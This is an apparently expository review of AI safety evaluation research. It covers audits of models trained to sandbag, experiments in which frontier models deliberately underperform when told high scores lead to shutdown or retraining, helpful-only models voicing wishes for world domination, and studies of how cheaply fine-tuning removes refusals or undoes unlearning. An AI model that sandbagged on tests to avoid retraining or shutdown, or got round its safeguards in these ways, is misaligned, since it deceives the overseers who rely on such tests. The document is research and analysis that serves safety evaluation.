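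The auditors then got permission to train the models, and trained them repeatedly on one correct answer that a stronger model had written. No other method worked as well, either in their audit or in the later, unblinded analysis.

| Training | Cedar, which held back broadly | Oak, which held back only on hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-refusal training | No recovery | No recovery |
| One correct answer from a different test | Large gains in most cases | Almost no gain |
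| One correct answer from the same test | Full recovery | Full recovery |

Oak's middle result differs from the earlier finding that unlocking spreads between skills because Greenblatt's models were also underperforming on the problems they trained on, so training had something to correct. Oak already performed as well as it could on the other tests. Redwood Research's first premise for fine-tuning is meant to exclude this failure, so testers can't count on harmless training tasks to expose selective sandbagging on dangerous ones.

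Training on the same test, by contrast, could raise scores too far. One demonstration raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. Honest models sometimes improved too, one by 10 points on hard science questions. Several models became almost unbeatable at noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the moves in the demonstration.

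These false alarms make fine-tuning a poor way to prove that a model is sandbagging, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. This matters less for a dangerous capability test, because the developer needs to know what the model can do, not why it scored low before. But Oak's extra 22 points suggest that a fine-tuned score may not reflect the ability a model had before fine-tuning.

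### What else changes when refusals are trained away

Anti-refusal training cut refusals almost to zero, but neither sandbagging model regained its skill, and scores on most tests fell. This raises doubts about helpful-only testing. Earlier researchers had more success with anti-refusal training, which Taylor and colleagues attribute to training data that was much closer to the tests.

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), a project from the Anthropic Fellows Program, examined other side effects in five existing helpful-only models, including versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The size of the effects varied widely. Jinx, a helpful-only version of the open-weight Qwen3-32B, often replied to innocent questions by suggesting crimes or expressing a wish for world domination. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave worrying answers much less often, and most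 of them were wishes for fewer restrictions. Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 had a more basic defect in that it still often refused requests.

OpenAI had seen something similar. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only GPT-4o used for the company's internal tests recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. The researchers thought the helpful-only training was the likely cause.

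Removing refusals doesn't always produce fuller answers either. When asked about topics the Chinese government considers sensitive, the ordinary Qwen3.5 model refused about 21% of the time and gave the government's line 72.5% of the time. A version with refusals suppressed stopped refusing but gave the government's line 96.5% of the time. A tester who counted only refusals would have called that version fully compliant. A dangerous capability test could go wrong in the same way if a model has learned both to refuse and to give evasive or false answers on hazardous subjects.

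To find the cause, the researchers trained their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. Training on examples of compliance with harmful requests, plus some mathematics to preserve general ability, reproduced many of the same problems. Replacing the harmful requests with an equal amount of harmless data did not produce such severe misalignment, so the compliance examples, rather than fine-tuning in general, probably caused it.

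To remedy this, the researchers gave the model a character to match its new behaviour. They wrote a constitution describing how a well-behaved helpful-only model acts, and trained the models on questions about it. In one version, they also trained on invented documents based on the constitution. Both versions complied with harmful requests while showing less misalignment, and refused when a developer told them to. They still tended to go along with users' delusions. The version with invented documents also sandbagged more on arithmetic, sometimes without any goal that would explain it.

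Most of these changes affect a model's behavior, and a model that expresses a wish for fewer restrictions may know as much virology as before. The changes that undermine a capability test are leftover refusals, lost ability and a greater tendency to sandbag. A developer can check the first two fairly easily by publishing the helpful-only model's refusal rate and running both versions on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If the helpful-only model does worse on those tasks, its score on the dangerous ones is probably too low.

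Sandbagging is harder to deal with. When given information that a high score would interfere with its assigned goal, the helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed on simple arithmetic much more often than the released version. The released version often identified the situation as a test and declined to underperform, while the helpful-only version prioritised its goal. A helpful-only model can therefore be a reasonable substitute for the released one when measuring knowledge but a bad one when measuring honesty, and developers shouldn't assume that findings about deception in one version apply to the other.

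### Whether current models sandbag

Models have become better at the deceptive reasoning involved since January 2025, when Redwood Research judged them barely capable of it. *Exploration Hacking* also reports tests on unmodified frontier models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers told the models that they were in training and that showing high ability would lead to shutdown or retraining, and varied how much other guidance they gave. When the models received full instructions, including a strategy for underperforming, Gemini's accuracy on biology questions fell by up to 58 percentage points and Claude's by about 45.

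That result shows ability and not inclination, since it depended largely on the instructions. When the models learned only that they were in training, most answered honestly, refused, or deliberately gave wrong answers to avoid spreading dangerous information. Such wrong answers are well-meant, but they spoil a capability test as thoroughly as scheming would and are harder to notice than refusals. This is a good reason to test a helpful-only model, provided that its training also removed the false answers.

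The models behaved somewhat worse in a second experiment, where they came across the information themselves. Twelve frontier models answered virology questions in an environment whose files described the training. Another AI model judged that they underperformed to avoid being changed by training in 17.9% of trials when the files contained the least information, and in 23.3% when they contained the most. The researchers conclude that current models don't underperform in this way spontaneously, and many did reason about the training without acting on it. Even so, 17.9% is a high rate for a test that is supposed to decide whether a model is released.

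Developers have begun to look for sandbagging in their own tests. Anthropic had another Claude model grade 1,000 test transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort, according to a summary titled *Sandbagging*. All 597 biology transcripts came from a helpful-only version. That makes sense for checking the biology scores, but given the Opus 4.5 result, it is less informative about the released model. A transcript review can also miss sandbagging like that of Cedar, which made the same sort of mistakes as a weaker model and left nothing suspicious to read.

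Ability is harder to measure when a model can tell that it is being tested. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reported that GPT-6 Astra showed much more awareness of being tested than its predecessor when OpenAI released it. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, thought this made its own tests much less valuable. OpenAI cautioned in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

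It is less clear whether fine-tuning would remove sandbagging that a frontier model chose on its own. The recoveries reported in *Exploration Hacking* and by Taylor and colleagues all involved smaller models that researchers had trained to hold back.

### Why an artificial lock may be too easy to open

Fine-tuning installed most of these locks, so it may be unusually good at removing them. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards. The models locked from the start did still unlock, and with a small number of demonstrations.

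On two of the four main tasks, training a locked model on the *weak* model's answers slightly raised its accuracy. Those answers contained nothing that could have taught the skill, so the training must have weakened the lock. The effect was too small to explain the main findings, but it is further evidence that unlocking these models isn't a demanding test of elicitation.

The researchers had also usually trained the hidden skills into the model only recently, which may have made them easier to bring out than skills learned from scattered passages in pre-training. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore expect their results to be more informative about deliberate sandbagging than about testers failing to bring out a skill, though such failures may be the more common problem.

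How a model learns to sandbag also matters. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning, without a password, to teach a model to sandbag whenever it recognised a test. Grafting still recovered about 99% of the gap when the answer was a single letter. But when the model wrote out its answers and the underperformance was spread across the text, grafting failed to restore fluent, correct answers in three of four usable runs. This failure is relevant to dangerous capability testing because most dangerous capabilities involve long answers.

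Real sandbagging could be easier to catch than that of Cedar and Oak, whose policy was built in. A model that decides for itself when to underperform may have to reason about it in text that testers can read, and Taylor and colleagues think this may be the best hope of detection. But they also warn that such a model could adapt to attempts to elicit its abilities, which a password lock can't do.

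For these reasons, the failures in these experiments are stronger evidence than the successes. If anti-refusal training can't remove a lock that one correct answer removes, a developer has little reason to trust it against a model that is sandbagging on purpose. One correct answer did unlock Cedar, but that is weaker evidence about a model whose skills nobody hid, because the tester has no password to check the result against.

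## Developers' worst-case fine-tuning studies before releasing weights

A developer has no direct way to unlock its model's full ability, but before publishing the weights it can fine-tune the model as an attacker would and measure how far the scores rise. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues published the results on 5 August.

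Developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated potential harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues consider this useful but flawed, because it measures the model as released, and a determined attacker would retrain it first. They therefore tried to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity.

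OpenAI did not specially train gpt-oss for AI self-improvement, the third field in its Preparedness Framework. The model was not close to the High threshold in that field, and its ordinary training had already included many software engineering and research tasks, so OpenAI expected little gain from more training. It still ran its self-improvement tests on both the released model and a version that did not refuse requests.

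### The attacker OpenAI assumed

The assumed attacker knows machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect training data on harmful skills and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, which is a sensible restriction because anyone who could would have little use for OpenAI's weights.

In some ways the team gave the attacker more than this. They used OpenAI's most effective internal reinforcement learning methods and the same software that trains OpenAI's reasoning models. Some of the biology data also took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have.

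In its review of the study, METR gives an example that falls outside these assumptions. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss heavily for its own purposes and publish the new weights. An attacker could start from those weights without paying for the extra training, so the attacker's own budget isn't a firm limit on how much training the model will receive.

### Removing the refusals

The anti-refusal stage used further reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0%. With some adjustment of the training settings, the model also kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

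This result is better than the one in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging audit, where anti-refusal training lowered most scores. It suggests that a developer with OpenAI's resources can avoid most of that drop.

### Biology

The team then trained gpt-oss on biology with a web browser, because earlier OpenAI work had found that browsing substantially raised scores on biology risk tests. The training data combined public and internal biology questions with the browsing tasks behind Deep Research, an OpenAI research tool. The model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team also had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

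OpenAI compared the result with a helpful-only version of o3 and with three open-weight Chinese models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Internal test | What the model has to do | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
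| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to look up | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain why an experiment failed, using unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |

The released gpt-oss scored 0 on the free-response test because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model exceeded the approximate expert baseline of 20%. Of the four tests, this was the only one that the released model refused to a substantial degree. The other three are mostly harmless proxy tests, so helpful-only training made less difference there.

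On protocol debugging, the fine-tuned model stayed below the experts despite the extra data. The baseline for ProtocolQA was 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For TroubleshootingBench, biologists with doctorates wrote up protocols they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, and 12 experts answered one question on each of 52 protocols. Its answers are therefore much harder to look up. A novice working alone would also badly need help finding out why an experiment has failed, so these two scores are probably better evidence about danger than the free-response score.

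SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, helped run four more tests, covering knowledge of pathogens, methods in molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and rare specialist expertise. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The other two Chinese models came out too late for SecureBio's analysis. Whether gpt-oss was below o3 in biology or level with it therefore depends on the choice of tests.

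The team also tried using more computation on each question by running the model several times and taking its most common answer. This did not raise the score on Tacit Knowledge, the only test for which they published these results.

### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden piece of text. The team took them from public competitions, choosing ones it had rated as high-school or college level and some it had not rated. The model worked in a terminal with common security tools and could browse the web, except for sites that published solutions. The team kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, which also included five simulated networks where the model had to chain several steps into a complete attack.

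The training achieved very little. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On the simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored 0% unless it received hints.

Every model scored 0%, which is good evidence that all of them lacked some skill that an autonomous attack would need, especially as four of the five networks were meant to be easy. But these scores can't show whether fine-tuning brought gpt-oss closer to success, or how much better the next model would have to be to succeed.

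### Why biology improved and hacking did not

Anti-refusal training and the browser produced most of the improvement in biology, but neither helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with the browser, 74% of the time the model did not try to use it, and browsing found something helpful for the task only 4% of the time.

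The model's mistakes were also mostly in how it worked through tasks, rather than in security. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled the time limits on its tools, dropped promising approaches and guessed when it should have kept working. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work through long tasks, and training it on a few hundred hacking puzzles did little to improve that skill.

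For hacking, the released score R and the helpful-only score H were about the same, and the fine-tuned score F was barely higher. In biology, R was far below H on the one test that triggered refusals, and much of the remaining gain came from a tool. The study therefore supports testing a helpful-only model with good tools more strongly than it supports task-specific fine-tuning. However, OpenAI had to try the fine-tuning to find out that it would add so little, and a small gain may also mean that the training wasn't very good.

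Wallace and colleagues give several reasons to suspect this. Their training sets were fairly small and had gaps. For example, the hacking puzzles included plenty of cryptography but no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, although other researchers had found that systems that split an attack among several AI agents do better. Much harmful ability also depends on knowledge, which further pre-training might supply better than reinforcement learning.

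OpenAI also tried other ways to make gpt-oss better at hacking. It trained the model on successful attempts by a forerunner of o3, and separately had gpt-oss propose several next steps and choose the best. Neither method raised its score by more than four percentage points.

### Letting the attacker retry

A real attacker can also run the same model again and again until an attack works. The team estimated the effect by fitting a curve to the professional challenges:

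share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how much the attempts resemble each other. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, but if it is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so retrying helps less.

Suppose the model solves 10% of challenges on its first attempt (an invented figure). It would need 14 attempts to solve 75% if α were 1, and about 170 if α were 0.5. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75%. That number is only a rough guide, because it is extrapolated well beyond the data and a caption in the same paper lists the level of a human professional as 50%.

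Whether needing 367 attempts would stop an attacker depends on the target. Someone searching open-source code for flaws can make every attempt on a private computer, where nobody will notice the failures, but someone breaking into a live network would probably set off alarms long before succeeding. A single score can't represent both cases, so developers have a good reason to publish results for several different numbers of attempts.

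### What halving the biology data did

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned by filtering hazardous material out of the pre-training text and cutting several biology datasets to about half their size. To check the effect of the halving, the team gave gpt-oss and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, the same anti-refusal training and compared them. The two models performed about as well as each other on general tests, but o4-mini's biology data had not been reduced in the same way.

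If the halving had worked, o4-mini should have been better at biology, but the two models scored about the same. A likely explanation is that important facts appear in many documents, so a model trained on half of them still learns most of the facts. The two models may also differ in other ways that hid a small effect.

Wallace and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that an attacker who gave gpt-oss more biology text might not gain much quickly either. The comparison supports this only for the kind of text that OpenAI halved. It provides little evidence about the hazardous documents that the filter removed completely, which Wallace and colleagues say might raise the scores if restored. Stricter filtering lowered hazardous knowledge in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, so the failure of halving doesn't show that filtering is ineffective in general.

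### From the scores to the decision to publish

The study contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, though Wallace and colleagues did not themselves make a final judgement of the risk. Their results support two separate arguments for release. The one about absolute risk runs through o3:

worst-case gpt-oss ≤ o3 < High threshold

The marginal-risk comparison is between gpt-oss and models that anyone could already download. If those models were nearly as capable, releasing gpt-oss would give attackers little additional capability.

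An obvious complaint about the second argument is that OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model. But this biases the comparison against gpt-oss. What matters is how far the release raises the worst case, and unless fine-tuning would make the rival worse,

F(gpt-oss) − F(rival) ≤ F(gpt-oss) − untuned score of the rival

For example, if the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 50 and an untuned rival scores 46 (again, invented numbers), gpt-oss appears to add 4 points. But if fine-tuning would raise the rival's score to 52, gpt-oss adds nothing. Wallace and colleagues accept that they underestimated the rivals, and most of the other differences in set-up probably favoured gpt-oss too, so the marginal argument is fairly solid for the skills they tested.

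OpenAI never measured the worst case for the Chinese models, so a finding that gpt-oss is comparable to them shows only that, if there is a danger, much of it existed before gpt-oss was released. It doesn't show that either is safe.

The absolute argument depends on o3, which was not far below the High threshold in biology. METR points out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. By July 2025 OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Because o3 was so close to the threshold, there is little room for error in measuring gpt-oss against it, and the SecureBio tests put gpt-oss and o3 about level.

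This kind of comparison also goes out of date. It worked in 2025 because o3 was below the High threshold. Now that GPT-6 Astra has reached Critical in cybersecurity, an open-weight model could be well behind the best closed one and still be very dangerous to release. The developer would have to compare its model with an older one known to be below the threshold, or with the threshold itself.

### METR's review

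METR's review is the best outside evidence on how well OpenAI did the work, but it examined only the method and did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR first read an early draft, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini, then questioned the researchers.

Of METR's 17 recommendations, seven were about elicitation, six were for additional tests, three were for more information and one was for a safeguard. METR marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR's table adds up to eight, possibly because METR counted one recommendation as only partly addressed.

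The review improved the study in ways that could have changed the result. METR asked for training data closer to ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the protocols with deliberate errors. METR also asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, which had overestimated performance in an earlier version, and OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. But OpenAI ran only two of the six proposed additional tests. OpenAI also excluded work that would take more than 14 business days from the review, so METR's approval of most of the urgent changes doesn't show that nothing else was worth doing.

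OpenAI only partly met one urgent request, which was for clear criteria for rating a model High. It said it makes an overall judgement from test results, likely threats, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning limits set before it saw the results. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them.

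Without those thresholds, outsiders can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most of the internal tests, but not that o3 itself scored below the thresholds. METR suggests that developers publish fixed thresholds. If new tests make that impractical, developers could show updated thresholds to the public or outside reviewers before running the tests that depend on them.

METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. METR says this didn't alter its conclusions, but it removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage, which concerned the request for clear thresholds, compared the published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential, as companies normally do, but the removal kept readers from seeing what had changed on the point where METR was least satisfied.

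### Inkling: similar reasoning with fewer figures

In July 2026, Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines released its first models, Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small, both with open weights. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported on Inkling's release day that Thinking Machines was holding back Inkling-Small's weights until it finished testing. The company published them about two weeks later.

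According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access for testing, and fine-tuned both models to see what they could do without safeguards. FAR.AI handled the outside tests on weapons and hacking. The company accepts that refusals can't be a lasting safeguard for an open-weight model. It credits OpenAI with the framework for fine-tuning safety.

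However, the company describes a less demanding study than OpenAI's. It fine-tuned the models to comply with harmful requests but does not mention training them on biology or hacking, so the scores are H, not F. It found that the helpful-only versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

Leaving out the task-specific training may not have mattered much, since it added little to gpt-oss's hacking ability. But the omission is odd for Thinking Machines, because Inkling's main attraction is that customers can adapt it. The company runs a service called Tinker for doing so, and its users will be training the model on specialised tasks from the start.

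The published documents also don't show how close the comparison was. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions "refusal-suppressed variants" but gives no scores for them, and neither does its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). Both cards do report how well the released models resist harmful requests, though the company says anyone can remove the safeguards being tested. On FORTRESS, a test that includes adversarial requests, Inkling scored 78.0% and Inkling-Small 71.6%.

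Willison (2026) remarked in *Inkling* that the first card was much shorter than usual for an American AI lab. One more table would have been enough to show the helpful-only scores beside those of the rival models. "Comparable" could mean a point below the best existing model or several points above it, and readers can't check the case for release without knowing which.

### Marginal risk as a reason to publish

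Thinking Machines based its decision to release Inkling mainly on marginal risk. It argued that models at least as strong as Inkling were already available to download and that defenders already had to deal with them. This argument is reasonable, though limited, and withholding Inkling would also have deprived researchers and legitimate users of the model.

But every developer can make the same argument about the release before its own. Suppose the threshold for severe danger is a score of 60 and the best open-weight model scores 45. If each new release adds 3 points, the fifth reaches 60, although none was much more capable than the one before. If the test has a margin of error of 5 points, each developer could truthfully say that its model's gain over the previous one was within that margin.

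Wallace and colleagues warn that each open-weight release can raise the baseline used to judge the next one, and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. They expected that even small open-weight models could reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace. Their own release made the problem slightly worse, since gpt-oss became part of the baseline.

A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI's High threshold in biology uses a 2021 baseline, so it does not loosen as stronger models come out. A developer can still use marginal risk to choose between options below the threshold, but it can't use other companies' releases to justify exceeding it. Thinking Machines has not yet set out such a limit. It describes its approach as a high-level framework and promises to publish stop conditions later.

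Marginal risk also depends on more than test scores. Wallace and colleagues note that two models with the same scores may differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune, and Thinking Machines says it considered whether Inkling made harmful abilities easier to use. The company's own models differ in how easy they are to run. At full precision, Inkling needs at least eight Nvidia B300 chips, while a compressed version of Inkling-Small runs on one and does slightly better on some coding tests.

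The difference is even larger for Inkling 2 Mini, which Thinking Machines released with open weights on 20 November 2026. According to the company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the model runs on a laptop and solves 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger Chinese model, solves 77.0%. By score alone, Inkling 2 Mini adds nothing to what people could already do, but someone who runs a model on a laptop doesn't need to rent servers, and no hosting company can notice misuse.

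### Offering the model with closed weights first

Thinking Machines also addresses the problem by widening access in stages. A model might go first to a small group of users, then to everyone through the company's servers, with its weights released only if the evidence supports it. Hosted fine-tuning is an intermediate stage in which the company can still cut off customers' access.

The company followed this approach with Inkling 2 Small, launched on 5 November 2026. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), customers could use and fine-tune the model on Tinker straight away but could not download it. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside testers had finished.

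Inkling 2 Small was a larger step in capability than the marginal-risk argument for the first Inkling models had to cover. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives it 31 points on a general capability index, 18 more than Inkling-Small. Once its weights were public, it would be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China. The index doesn't measure dangerous skills, but a jump of this size is a good reason to repeat the worst-case tests rather than rely on the July results. Chinese models still set the baseline for marginal risk. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for instance, did better than Inkling 2 Small on several coding tests.

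A closed first stage is useful because the developer can still withhold the weights if it discovers that customers are training the model for something dangerous, or that a tester has found a much better way to elicit a skill. A week is very little time to discover either. It is shorter than the 14 business days OpenAI allowed for METR's proposals, and few customers will have finished a serious fine-tuning project by then.

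The announcement also gave an expected release date before outside testing was complete. Thinking Machines might well have delayed if the testers had found a problem, since under its policy stages do not automatically end in open weights. That would be easier to rely on if the company had said in advance what result would make it wait.

Some open-weight releases don't need a new study of this kind. OpenAI later published gpt-oss-safeguard, two models it had fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content according to a written policy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* refers readers to the worst-case study of the original. An attacker could already download and retrain gpt-oss, so a version specialised in classifying text probably offers little extra. The same reasoning would not cover a version of gpt-oss trained extensively on biology.

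## Experiments on how easily fine-tuning restores refused or missing skills

The work needed to undo an open-weight model's safeguards depends on how the developer made it safe. If the model only refuses dangerous requests, an attacker just has to change its behaviour. If the developer kept hazardous text out of the training data, the attacker has to find the missing knowledge and teach it to the model. Some developers also try to erase knowledge after the model has learned it, but this protects the model much less than leaving it out of the training data.

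### How cheaply refusals come off

In 2026 Yong and colleagues published an independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that it was about as capable as the closed models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on dual-use tasks, which have both harmless and dangerous applications, but refused fewer requests related to weapons. Fine-tuning that cost about $500 then removed most of its refusals with little loss of ability. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget, at least 2,000 times as much.

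Smaller models are no harder to alter. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering, meaning changes to a model's weights or internal activity, on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They ran 40 trials of each kind on each model to find the most effective settings. An automated grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model, including five that other researchers had hardened, scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack on it. In a shorter set of trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to alter.

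The researchers counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that limit, the most damaging settings lowered the score of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 59% to 18%. A model damaged that much may comply with every request and still be of little use to an attacker.

Attackers gain more from removing refusals in larger models. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* on Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, using a FAR.AI metric that multiplies accuracy by compliance. Accuracy on questions about hazardous biology rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Compliance with dangerous requests was usually below 5% before removal and as high as 95% afterwards.

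At 95% compliance, the smallest model's effective dangerous capability would be 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52, and the largest model's would be 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81. With safeguards in place, almost every model scored below 0.05, regardless of size. A developer that tested only the released versions would therefore see scores that barely changed with model size, even as the underlying danger rose. Qwen-2.5 models showed the same pattern, though two families are too few to establish a general rule.

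The absolute numbers are less informative than the trend. The biology questions are multiple choice with four options, so a model that guessed at random and complied 95% of the time would score 0.24. The questions are also harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues note that the score will be too high if models are worse at answering the dangerous ones. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although larger models lost less. Suppressing the internal activity associated with refusal caused no material loss.

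Many people who want a model without refusals won't have to alter one themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards are already available. Two such models in the July 2026 pilot of Tech Against Terrorism's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. Across all 27 models in the pilot, 57% of responses were full refusals.

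Two altered models are a very small sample, and a model can comply and still give bad advice. But the pilot asked each question once, with no follow-up or jailbreak, so it probably understates what a persistent user could get from the models that refused. Some models also need little alteration for certain tasks. For example, a government test found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits.

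Closed models are not exempt, since researchers have also produced models that comply with harmful requests through companies' own fine-tuning services.

For safeguards that consist only of refusals, these results support Bowen and colleagues' view that a developer should assume someone will remove them. The helpful-only score is therefore more useful than the exact cost of removal, because it shows what the model can do for an attacker once the refusals are gone.

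### Knowledge that developers tried to erase

Unlearning is further training intended to make a model forget a subject. If it worked, an attacker would have to teach the subject again from scratch. Che, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology, then tried to recover that knowledge with five attacks that used only prompts and six that changed the model's weights or internal activity.

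The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly, and random guessing would score 25%. The share recovered below is calculated the same way as for password-locked models, with 70% as full ability.

| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | Recovered by the best prompt attack | Recovered by the best tampering attack | Conversation quality (original: 0.78) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
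| ELM | 24% | 30% | 102% | 0.76 |
| Circuit-breaking | 26% | 5% | 91% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 18% | 70% | 0.68 |
| TAR | 28% | 2% | 19% | 0.12 |

Tampering restored nine-tenths of the model's biology knowledge after circuit-breaking, whereas a tester who tried only prompts would have concluded that almost all of it was gone. Che and colleagues found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo the leading methods for removing knowledge. That is far too little training to teach a model much biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

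TAR appears to resist fine-tuning, but this has little practical value because a developer could hardly release a model as badly damaged as the ones tested. Tamirisa et al. (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, designed it to survive hundreds of steps of fine-tuning and reported that it preserved harmless abilities. But in tests by Che and colleagues, the TAR model could barely hold a conversation. Hossain and colleagues found that a TAR version trained to refuse scored about 18% on general knowledge before any attack, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Some of that loss came from failing to follow the answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

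Outside testers generally find that safeguards resist less fine-tuning than their inventors report. Casper and colleagues write that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outsiders have confirmed resistance to several hundred training steps at most. This gap need not mean the inventors were careless. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi et al. (2025) examined several cases and found that such tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is. They advise researchers to limit their claims to well-defined attackers.

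### Knowledge that the model never learned

Filtering the training data has given much better results. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with documents about hazardous biology removed. Their stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training documents. A more selective filter passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which could approve them. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

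Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original biology test, so the researchers had to revise it before they could rely on it. They removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a separate, harder version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

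They then fine-tuned the models on biology papers related to the removed subjects. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). That was more than ten times as much as the comparison unlearning methods withstood. They stopped there because they had gone through the whole dataset twice, so the experiment did not show how much fine-tuning would break the protection.

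Ordinary fine-tuning showed the same difference. Training on Wikipedia articles, which was not aimed at restoring the biology knowledge, quickly undid circuit-breaking but gave the filtered models none of the missing knowledge. This matters for accidental harm because a company that adapts a circuit-broken open-weight model for its own business might restore the dangerous knowledge without intending to.

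#### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that non-experts would find hard on their own but trivial with the summary of a scientific paper. When the prompt included the summary, the filtered models performed well. Adding circuit-breaking prevented this by impairing the model's use of hazardous biology even when it was in the prompt. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

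How much this weakens filtering is debatable. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model, which is convincing for a single fact but less so for a long project in which the user doesn't know what to look for. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search more effectively than novices, so a model that knows the field may also search better than one that doesn't. As of their March 2026 paper, nobody had tested this directly in large models. The answer would determine how much filtering protects against a novice with a web browser, the situation most biology thresholds describe.

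#### Whether 10,000 steps is enough

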